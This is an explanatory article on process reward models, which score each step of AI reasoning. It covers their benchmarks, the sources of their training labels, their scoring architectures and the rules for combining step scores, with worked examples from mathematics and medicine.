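# Process reward models: checking the facts in AI reasoning step by step in high-stakes uses

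## What is a process reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually one written by another AI model. Older scorers rated only the solution as a whole, so they could not show where it went wrong. Researchers built most PRMs to check mathematics, but some now build them for medicine and other fields where a false step can do harm even when the conclusion is right.

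The reasoning comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, a fragment of a word at a time. Such models tend to do better on hard problems if they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, including false starts and second attempts, before they answer.

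A step is one unit of the chain of thought that receives its own score, often a sentence or a paragraph. The boundaries between steps are not always obvious. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions for *ProcessBench*, a test of PRMs, they found that some were divided into short fragments and others into long paragraphs, each containing several inferences. They had a language model divide every solution again before any expert looked at it.

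The policy model writes the reasoning (the name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever chooses the next action), and the reward model scores it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for the scores. In selection, the policy model writes, say, eight solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-N. In training, an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring reasoning becomes more likely. Developers also use the scores to filter the examples from which a model will later learn. A bad score in selection leads to one bad pick, while in training the policy model can learn the reward model's mistakes.

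### One solution, three scorers

One of the problems in ProcessBench asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

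That makes n equal to 28, but the correct answer is 152. The error is in step 3, where the identity is missing a minus sign. It should be cos θ = −cos(180° − θ).

A verifiable reward is a training reward that a rule or program computes by checking the final answer, with no learned scorer. Here the program compares 28 with 152 and returns zero. For code, the equivalent is to run the code against a set of tests. Such checks take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they need a reference answer, and Liu and colleagues point out that many problems lack one.

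An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, having been trained on examples marked by whether the final answer was right. (Some authors use the name for any model that scores a complete response.) An ORM needs no reference answer when it is in use. Given the four steps, it returns a single number, perhaps 0.15, as its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. In symbols, the score is r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem and τ is the whole chain.

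A PRM returns a numerical score for every step. For this solution, a good one might return 0.98, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.30 (invented figures). The usual formula is rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), where the score rᵢ for step i depends on the problem p, the earlier steps τ₁…τᵢ₋₁ and the step τᵢ itself. Because the score doesn't depend on later steps, a PRM of this kind can score a solution while the policy model is still writing it.

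Step 4 scored 0.30 even though its inference is valid. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but the step works on a quantity that was already wrong. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of steps after the first error as ambiguous. Whether step 4 should get a high or low score depends on what the score is supposed to mean.

### What makes a step good

Calling a step "good" can mean at least four things. *MedPRMBench* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests PRMs on medical reasoning with 14 kinds of planted error, and its examples help distinguish these meanings.

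A step can be good in the sense that it follows logically from earlier steps. The step "a persistent high fever caused the patient's dehydration" fails in this sense if an earlier step was "the patient has no fever," whether or not the patient actually had a fever.

A reasoning step can be good because it is factually true. Reasoning from diagnostic criteria that the profession has since abandoned may be deductively valid, but its premise is false.

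A step can be good because the evidence at hand supports it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a reasoning chain with a step stating that a patient's creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) is normal, which leads to the conclusion that an injected contrast dye is safe. The question contains no creatinine result. The claim might be true, since many patients have normal creatinine, but nothing in the record supports it, so a doctor who relied on it would be guessing.

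Finally, a step can be good because it makes a correct final answer more likely. Liu and colleagues call this the step's value, as distinct from its correctness, and note that a logically correct step may not raise the chance of a correct answer. Restating the question is correct but makes no progress. A step can also have high value without being justified, as when it is a lucky guess.

Step-level factuality means that what a step asserts is true and the available evidence supports it. Grounding means checking a step against an outside source, such as a guideline, a patient record or a tool's output.

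In mathematics, a false step is generally also an invalid one, because almost everything relevant is in the problem statement or follows from it. The missing minus sign in step 3 above, for example, makes that step both false and invalid. Checking a step also doesn't require an outside record such as a patient file. This makes mathematics a convenient place to develop PRMs, but a PRM can do well there without anyone finding out whether it has learned to detect validity or truth.

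Even in mathematics, a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues asked experts to inspect solutions with correct final answers and counted how many contained a faulty step. The share was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH (a set of competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the share rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote solutions.

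*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), another test of PRMs, includes a detailed example. The problem is to find the product of four cosine expressions, and the correct value is 1/8. Halfway through, with a product of sines left to compute, the solution switches to the formula for a sum of sines, makes an arithmetic error, drops that approach and states 1/8 anyway. The reference labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, including step 9, which only states the sum formula and does so correctly. Its label can only mean that the step is irrelevant to the argument, so relevance is yet another sense of "good".

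Math-Shepherd-7B, a PRM whose training labels estimate how likely each step is to lead to the right answer, gave steps 8 to 13 scores between 72 and 79 out of 100. It gave the last correct step before them 79. The scores for steps 8 to 13 are clearly bad when judged by the reference labels, which mark those steps as wrong. They are easier to defend as estimates of whether a step will lead to the right answer, because the solution did reach it. One example can't establish why the model gave these scores.

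Outside mathematics, too, an argument can be valid and still rest on something false. A legal argument can follow logically from a statute that the legislature repealed last year, or cite a judgment that no court ever gave. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where sound reasoning depends more on pharmacology, pathology and clinical guidelines than on rules of logic, and has to combine a patient's history with examination findings, laboratory tests and scans.

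Medicine, law and finance are the main high-stakes uses because people act on the reasoning and can lose their health, liberty or savings before anyone notices a mistake. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats high-stakes domains as a separate group of applications, alongside mathematics, code and software agents. The stakes also vary between steps in a chain of reasoning. An unnecessary MRI scan for an obvious case of appendicitis wastes money and time, but a high dose of an anti-inflammatory drug for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin can cause a dangerous bleed.

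### A right diagnosis from an invented test

A single chain in MedPRMBench shows how all of these meanings differ. Its diagnosis, immature teratoma (a tumour that grows from germ cells), is correct. But step 5 reports a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that doctors measure in the blood when they suspect certain germ cell tumours, and the question gives no AFP result. Steps 8 and 9 then use this invented result as evidence.

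The scorers would treat this chain very differently:

| Scorer | Likely result on the AFP chain |
|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | Full marks, because the diagnosis matches the answer key |
| Outcome reward model | A high score if it works well, because its job is to predict whether the answer is right |
| PRM that scores value | High scores throughout, possibly highest around step 5 if the invented result points towards the diagnosis |
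| PRM that scores logical validity | High scores at steps 8 and 9, which follow from step 5; step 5 itself could go either way |
| PRM that scores truth from its own medical knowledge | Uncertain at step 5, since an invented result can be medically plausible |
| PRM that checks each step against the question | A low score at step 5, and at steps 8 and 9 for resting on it |

Only the scorer in the last row reliably catches the problem. It does so by detecting that the question never mentions the test, which doesn't require deep knowledge of tumours.

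Although the diagnosis was right, the error in step 5 would matter in a clinic, unlike on an exam. A doctor who read the chain would believe that someone had run an AFP test, and might not order one. The correct diagnosis also did not depend on step 5, and the same kind of error could lead to a wrong conclusion for the next patient.

Wu and colleagues planted the errors in their test, using language models to write them and physicians to review them. Invented information appears in 2,640 of the 6,500 corrupted chains in the test set, but that proportion reflects the designers' choices, so it is not an estimate of how often models invent test results unprompted.

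### How researchers test a PRM

There are two standard tests, and they ask different things of the scorer.

ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of them agreed. A PRM produces numbers, which are usually converted into an answer with a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses ProcessBench to test error-finding, takes the first step whose score falls below 0.5. With the invented scores for the cosine problem, that rule picks step 3, which is correct.

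ProcessBench measures two accuracies, the share of faulty solutions in which a PRM finds the exact first error and the share of error-free solutions it passes. It reports their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number. A PRM that scores 40% on the first and 90% on the second gets 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.55. A PRM that accepted every step would pass all the error-free solutions but still score zero, because it would find no errors.

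This design avoids the puzzle about step 4 of the cosine problem because steps after the first error don't count. But a medical test built the same way would cover only step 5 of the AFP chain, so it wouldn't show whether the scorer detected that steps 8 and 9 depended on step 5.

PRMBench labels every step in its 6,216 problems, for a total of 83,456 labels. Song and colleagues started from correct solutions and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain particular kinds of errors, including circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. The errors in ProcessBench are more realistic because they occurred naturally, but planted errors let researchers see which kinds a scorer misses.

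PRMBench's headline figure, the PRMScore, uses the more common meaning of F1, which is unrelated to the ProcessBench figure of the same name except that both are harmonic means. Take 20 steps, of which 4 are wrong. A PRM flags 5 steps, and 3 of those really are wrong. Its precision, the share of its flags that are justified, is 3/5. Its recall, the share of wrong steps that it flags, is 3/4. F1 on wrong steps is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 0.67. The same sum works for correct steps. The PRM accepted 15 steps, 14 of them rightly, out of 16 correct ones, and that gives an F1 of 0.90. Then

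PRMScore = ½ · F1 on wrong steps + ½ · F1 on correct steps = 0.785,

or 78.5 on the usual scale of 100. Song and colleagues leave the two weights as symbols in their formula. Wu and colleagues, who adopt the measure for medicine, set each to one half.

A PRM that catches few or no wrong steps can still get a PRMScore well above zero. If the PRM in this example had accepted all 20 steps, its F1 would be zero on wrong steps and 0.89 on correct steps, for a PRMScore of about 44. Wu and colleagues produced such a model as a check by training it only on correct steps. It caught no errors and scored 38.5. On PRMBench itself, the PRM ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps and caught 21.2% of wrong ones, yet scored 60, ten points above random guessing.

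In high-stakes uses, it helps to measure error recall and false alarms separately. Error recall is the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags. A false alarm is a correct step, or a chain with no errors, that it flags as wrong. Adjusting the threshold to catch more errors usually causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on who reads the flags. A hospital pharmacist who double-checks every flagged prescription may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one drug interaction, until there are so many that the pharmacist stops reading them.

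## Where do the step labels come from, and what do they measure?

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps already carry labels. Call a step's label y, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and the PRM's score for that step r. Training usually adjusts the PRM to reduce

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Over many similar steps, this loss is lowest when r equals their average label, so the PRM learns to predict the label. Its score therefore estimates whatever the label records, which could be a mathematician's approval or whether the solution could still end up correct.

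Developers get their labels mainly from human markers, from sampled continuations of the solution, from a second language model or from formal verification software.

### Human markers

Uesato and colleagues collected human step labels for grade-school mathematics in 2022. The best-known set, PRM800K, came from OpenAI a year later with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps in solutions that a model built on GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. The dataset has about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

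Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A step was positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, easy to check and made progress towards the solution. It was neutral if it met all of these conditions except progress, or if it was a doubtful case, such as a technically valid step that was a poor idea. All other steps were negative. A positive label therefore combines at least two of the meanings of "good" from the previous section, correctness and progress. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues thought the answer would help labellers notice their own misunderstandings, but it may also have made them harsher on solutions that were visibly heading towards a different one.

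Because human marking is expensive, the team tried to select solutions whose labels would improve the PRM. The policy model wrote many solutions to each problem, the current PRM ranked them, and labellers received the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these must have contained at least one bad step that the PRM had rated too highly. The team then retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process, for a total of ten rounds. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

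Labellers stopped at the first negative step in nearly all of the PRM800K data, so a PRM can learn almost nothing from it about steps that follow a mistake, such as the fourth step in the cosine problem.

The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from up to 1,860 attempts at each. That was impressive in 2023, but *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that gets 85.2% on the same problems, now known as MATH500, with a single attempt at each. Researchers still use the dataset behind the 2023 result to train and compare PRMs.

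Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI accepted labellers who agreed with its researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, which leaves room for a fair number of errors. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues note in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) that the ProcessBench team discarded 30% of the solutions it had annotated because the expert annotators disagreed too much.

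### Sampled continuations

Most groups can't afford hundreds of thousands of human labels, and many instead use Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the quality of a step by random sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define that quality as the step's "potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they have a language model, the completer, continue the solution N times after that step, and they compare each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

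Suppose the question is how many tablets a patient needs for all of 2024, at one a day. The correct answer is 366, but a solution contains the false step "2024 is not a leap year". The completer writes eight continuations from that step. Six end with 366, after adding up the days month by month or noting that 2024 is divisible by 4, and two end with 365. The false step gets a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75 and a hard label of "correct", because most of the continuations correct the error.

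The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the hard label "wrong".

A Monte Carlo label measures how likely a given completer is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is true. A different completer can give the same step a different label. Math-Shepherd found that larger completers produced better labels, and that labels were markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions under test.

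Sampling more continuations doesn't fix this. It makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the chance of success, but it makes the hard label more likely to mark a false step correct. If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the step gets a hard label of "correct" with probability 34% at four continuations, 57% at eight and 81% at sixteen. Math-Shepherd reports a similar effect in a comparison of hard labels with the team's own marks on 160 steps from grade-school problems. Agreement was 86% with four continuations and fell with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. The 86% doesn't directly measure the quality of the Math-Shepherd training data, because it came from a completer with 70 billion parameters and the training labels came from one with 7 billion.

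The problem would be worse for multiple-choice questions, which are common in medical and legal exams. A completer that guessed at random among four options would have a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight tries. Nearly every step would then get a hard label of "correct", including steps that invent a test result.

In their 2026 survey, Zheng and colleagues write that Math-Shepherd validates steps "using symbolic tools and consistency-checking heuristics", which appears to be a mistake. The method in the original paper samples continuations and compares their final answers with the key. The closest the paper comes to a heuristic check is a comparison with two older labelling methods, which matched steps against reference solutions. Those methods agreed with the human marks 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 85% for Math-Shepherd with a completer similar in size to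 the larger of their models. The difference matters because Math-Shepherd's labels don't test whether a step is valid, as a symbolic check would.

Monte Carlo labels are cheaper than human ones but still use a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a solution of 16 steps needs 128. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. It cuts a failed solution in half and samples continuations from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half the same way. If none does, it searches the first half. In one example, a quarter of the continuations succeed from step 4, half succeed from step 6 and none succeed from step 7, so the method labels step 7 as the first error. For 16 steps,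 this takes four cuts and 32 continuations. In general, with M steps and k continuations from each sampled point, the total grows with k log M, compared with kM for the step-by-step method.

OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for errors. It prioritizes those that started from a promising point but still reached a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues took this idea from OpenAI's way of choosing solutions. They collected 15 million labels and used 1.5 million of them for training. With the same computing budget, the step-by-step method produced 200,000 labels.

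OmegaPRM's search assumes that a solution can't recover once it has gone wrong. The leap-year step breaks this assumption, and OmegaPRM would miss that step, as Math-Shepherd would. OmegaPRM's steps are also poorly suited to checking facts. Luo and colleagues let any run of consecutive text count as a step, and a step that stops mid-sentence may not contain a claim to check. Both methods also need an answer key, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out open-ended tasks without one.

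### A second model or a proof checker

A language model can also label the steps directly. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from their own company, Alibaba, to verify each step of 860,000 solutions. Unlike a Monte Carlo label, a label made this way is about the step itself, but it is only as reliable as the model that made it. In the team's tests on ProcessBench, the same model found the exact first error in 63% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems and in only 37% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Kamoi and colleagues object that this approach merely distils a stronger model's abilities into the PRM. Presumably it would also pass on the stronger model's factual errors, a greater concern when the PRM checks claims about drug interactions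 than when it checks algebra.

Kamoi and colleagues prefer formal verification software, which checks reasoning written in a strict logical notation. Their method, FoVer, uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof checker. To test a step, Z3 checks whether the premises cited in the step could all be true while its conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the step is valid.

One of their examples starts from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A. The goal is to prove C, and a model writes two steps:

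1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

Step 1 passes, because "A implies B", "A" and "not B" can't all hold. Step 2 fails, because B could be true and C false without contradicting anything the step cites. It should have cited "B implies C". Yet C does follow from the original premises, so a check of the final answer would mark the solution correct, and a Monte Carlo label for step 2 would probably also be high.

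The software FoVer uses to label steps doesn't make the kinds of mistakes that people and the models used in Monte Carlo labelling make. FoVer also needs only one model call per solution, while a typical Monte Carlo method needs eight per step. Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps of formal logic and formal proofs, half of them wrong, and trained two small models on them. They then tested both models on ordinary mathematics in ProcessBench and measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct step outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. That probability rose from 67% to 77% for one model and from 76% to 86% for the other, so the training did transfer to reasoning in plain English.

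There is less evidence that training on formal labels helps with facts. On a set of exam questions that excludes mathematics, Kamoi and colleagues used each PRM to choose among seven solutions. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.8% with one model and rose from 58.0% to 60.4% with the other, and neither change was statistically significant. This isn't surprising, because a formal label measures whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and Z3 can't check whether a premise such as "this patient has normal kidneys" is true. The training can also make a PRM too strict. One of the FoVer models lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

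Planting errors in correct solutions is another easy way to get step labels, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. Kamoi and colleagues consider these errors unnatural.

### Which labels teach a PRM to find errors

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same base model on labels from three of these sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and had it choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics tests.

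| Training labels | Training samples | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, and it used the least data. The comparison between the PRMs trained on judge and Monte Carlo labels is the cleanest, because both learned from the same solutions in the Qwen team's data. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, also contains different solutions (a different model wrote them, and OpenAI picked ones that a PRM would misjudge), so its lead may not come entirely from human judgement.

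The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels had the best F1 of the three on grade-school problems, at 74, but it did poorly on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41% of error-free solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 87% for the one trained on human labels. This would make sense if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, causing those steps to be labeled "wrong".

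To address this, the team used a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo method agree on where the first error is. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this data was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3.

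Filtering also affected whether hard or soft labels worked better. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps against 63.3% for hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on unfiltered data and a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. They argue that whether a step is correct should not be a matter of degree, and that a soft label of 0.6 on a flawless step only adds noise to the PRM's training. Eight continuations also give a crude estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the true chance of success is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one continuation to succeed, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

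### Right answers from wrong steps

In the last column of the table, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels are best at selection, although they are second worst at finding errors. The differences in that column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all four PRMs, with 66.2%. Still, the pattern helps to explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Both Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM claimed to beat human labels. Luo and colleagues, for example, reported 69.4% on MATH500 with their own labels and 67.6% with PRM800K, using PRM scores to weight a vote between 64 solutions. But both groups based this claim on final answers, and Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer.

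Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N overstates a PRM's ability to check steps. A PRM gains a point by accepting a solution with a faulty step but a right answer, and may lose one by rejecting it. Tuning a PRM for best-of-N may therefore make it more like an ORM. The team found signs of this in four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's. In over 40% of solutions, these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually just states the answer.

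In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same bias more directly. They had a small language model write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and coding problems, and checked the final answers automatically. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, separately judged whether the intermediate steps were valid. This gave four groups:

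- near ideal, with sound reasoning and a right answer
- near-miss, with largely sound reasoning and a wrong answer
- lucky guess, with flawed reasoning and a right answer
- fully bad, with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

Two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B, gave the solutions scores that correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. Lucky guesses scored about as well as near-ideal solutions, and near-misses scored about as badly as fully bad ones.

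The result for near-misses may not be a fault. If a solution's score depends on its worst step, a single slip at the end should lower it, even with a perfect PRM. The result for lucky guesses is harder to excuse. Wang and colleagues suggest that PRMs are biased towards outcomes because developers typically train them on reasoning filtered by its final answer. But this explanation doesn't fit the first of their two PRMs, which Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K. People labelled each step in its training data, and most of the solutions in that data end in a wrong answer.

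A simpler explanation is that this PRM misses most errors of any kind on hard problems. In Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over the three harder problem sets in ProcessBench, it locates the first error in 38% of all faulty solutions and in 37% of those with a right answer. A right answer hardly affects its performance, but it still accepts many faulty solutions that have one. The PRM that the same team trained on Math-Shepherd's labels locates only 10% of first errors overall and 5% when the answer is right.

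## How are steps scored and the scores combined?

Most PRMs turn the text of a step into a numerical score in one of three ways. A discriminative PRM outputs the score directly, while a generative PRM writes a critique of the step first. An implicit PRM learns only from final answers, and its step scores are a by-product.

### Scoring a step directly

A discriminative PRM is a language model with a different final layer. The usual final layer gives a probability for every possible next word. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two small layers that output a single number, f, at the end of each step. The score is

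r_t = σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the problem and s₁…s_t are the steps so far. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so 3 becomes 0.95, 0 becomes 0.5 and −0.4 becomes 0.40. Training minimizes the loss from the previous section, known as cross-entropy, over all the labelled steps.

This method uses the least compute because the PRM processes the solution once and generates no text. But it gives no reason for a low score, and it can't use more compute on a difficult step.

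### Writing a critique first

A generative PRM keeps the usual final layer. It writes a critique of the step and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues give the score as

r_t = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no)),

where q_yes and q_no are the raw numbers behind the probabilities of the two words. This equals P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 18%, "no" 72% and other words the remaining 10%, the score is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20.

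Developers train a generative PRM on examples of good critiques, and it may need few of them if the underlying model can already reason. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built one called ThinkPRM with 1% of the labels in PRM800K. They had a reasoning model criticize solutions from that dataset and kept 1,000 critiques that agreed with the human labels on every step. These cover about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all 712,000. (The 1% counts only the critiques they kept. They must have used further labels to reject the others.)

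ThinkPRM beat the discriminative PRM by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. On the benchmark's two hardest problem sets, fine-tuning raised the F1 of the 14-billion-parameter version from 72.8 and 67.8 to 87.3 and 85.7. Part of that gain came from more critiques reaching a usable verdict. Before fine-tuning, 13% to 19% had none, often because the model got stuck in a loop, compared with about 2% afterwards. These F1 figures aren't comparable with the ProcessBench scores in the previous section. They appear to measure a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, since random guessing would score 39.1 and 32.7, whereas the usual test requires the exact position of the first error.

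ThinkPRM also did better at choosing answers outside mathematics, by 8 percentage points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

ThinkPRM uses extra computation to write its critiques. Khalifa and colleagues report that most critiques are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per solution. They also found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would change few of the flags. This makes it hard for a hospital to catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Once ThinkPRM has marked one step wrong, it is also more likely to mark later steps wrong.

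*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added code to the critiques. For each step, its PRM writes an analysis and a short Python program to test it. The PRM reads the program's output before it answers yes or no.

They trained it on 23,000 examples with improved Monte Carlo labels. A step counts as correct only if the completer's success rate after the step is at least 80% of its rate before the step. This rule can catch the false leap-year step from the previous section. If the completer always succeeded before that step and succeeded 75% of the time after it, the ratio is 0.75, so the step is labeled "wrong".

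The version with 7 billion parameters scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one attempt at each critique, and 80.5 when the team averaged the scores from eight attempts. That is better than the 78.3 of the Qwen team's discriminative PRM, which is ten times as large. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis:

| What the PRM does before it answers | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
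| Writes and runs code | 69.6 |
| Writes an analysis | 78.8 |
| Writes an analysis, then writes and runs code | 80.5 |

The last three rows are averages of eight attempts. Adding code to the analysis raised the score by less than two points, even in mathematics, where a program can check much of the work. Code would presumably help less in medicine, because neither code nor Z3 can check facts about the patient.

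Eight attempts require eight critiques and eight programs for every step. *GenPRM* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that the extra attempts raised scores more on Omni-MATH (from 69.8 to 76.8) than on grade-school problems (from 78.7 to 81.0). Zhao and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed number of tokens, and found that generating more solutions and taking a simple vote worked better when that number was small, while generating more critiques worked better when it was large.

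Special training may not be necessary. QwQ-32B, the general reasoning model that generated the critiques used to train GenPRM, scored 83.7 on ProcessBench in the same comparison, higher than any version of GenPRM. GenPRM offers most of that ability in a smaller model.

### Doing without step labels

An implicit PRM starts from two copies of the same language model. Developers leave one copy unchanged and train the other, using only labels for whether each solution's final answer was right. The usual score for a step is

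r_t = β · log(P_trained(step) / P_original(step)),

where each P is the probability that a copy gives to the text of the step, following everything before it, and β is a constant. Adding up these scores gives the score for the whole solution, and training makes this total high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest. If β is 1 and the trained copy finds a step twice as probable as the original does, the step scores log 2, or 0.69.

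This procedure gives the model no information about which step was wrong, and the results suffer. Two implicit PRMs in Zhao and colleagues' comparison scored about 31 on ProcessBench. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on the same data and used them to guide searches for solutions to MATH500 problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy model and the largest search, the implicit PRM reached 52.6% and an ordinary discriminative one 60.1%. The team was testing its own rival method, which reached 64.1%. An implicit PRM seems a poor choice for checking facts, because its training data counts a correct diagnosis as a success even if it rests on an invented test.

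The newest way to avoid step labels is to ask a general decision model a question about each step. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines this as a model that takes a text and a set of questions with fixed answer options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a commercial decision model, Jev 1.13, with no further training. Their method, DM-PRM, scores each step in an AI agent's log by the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the step made progress towards completing the task.

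They used these scores to train a small language model to do household tasks in a text game and to shop on a simulated website. The model succeeded at 90.0% of the household tasks and 72.2% of the shopping tasks, compared with 66.3% and 59.1% when trained on outcomes alone. Scoring cost under $20 for each training run on the household tasks.

These results are about whether a step makes progress, not whether it is true. Fan and colleagues also gave the decision model the outcome of each episode, which nobody knows while a diagnosis is still being made. A developer could instead ask the model whether the patient's record supports a step, but the paper doesn't test that. The paper reports that on ProcessBench and three similar tests, the decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand problems, compared with $10.70 to $27.20 for a leading language model. It gives no accuracy figures for those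 tests.

None of these methods consults an outside source by default, though some newer scorers retrieve evidence before they judge a step.

### From step scores to one verdict

To choose between two chains of reasoning, a developer has to combine each chain's step scores into one number. Suppose chain A has five steps, scored 0.95, 0.97, 0.40, 0.96 and 0.94, and chain B has ten steps, each scored 0.90.

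| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Preferred chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | B |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.35 | B, narrowly |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.90 | B |
| Last step | 0.94 | 0.90 | A |

Chain A has a step that the PRM scores as more likely wrong than right, and the last-step rule leaves that score out. The product is only slightly higher for chain B, although every step in B looks sound. An eleventh step at 0.90 would lower chain B's product to 0.31, below chain A's.

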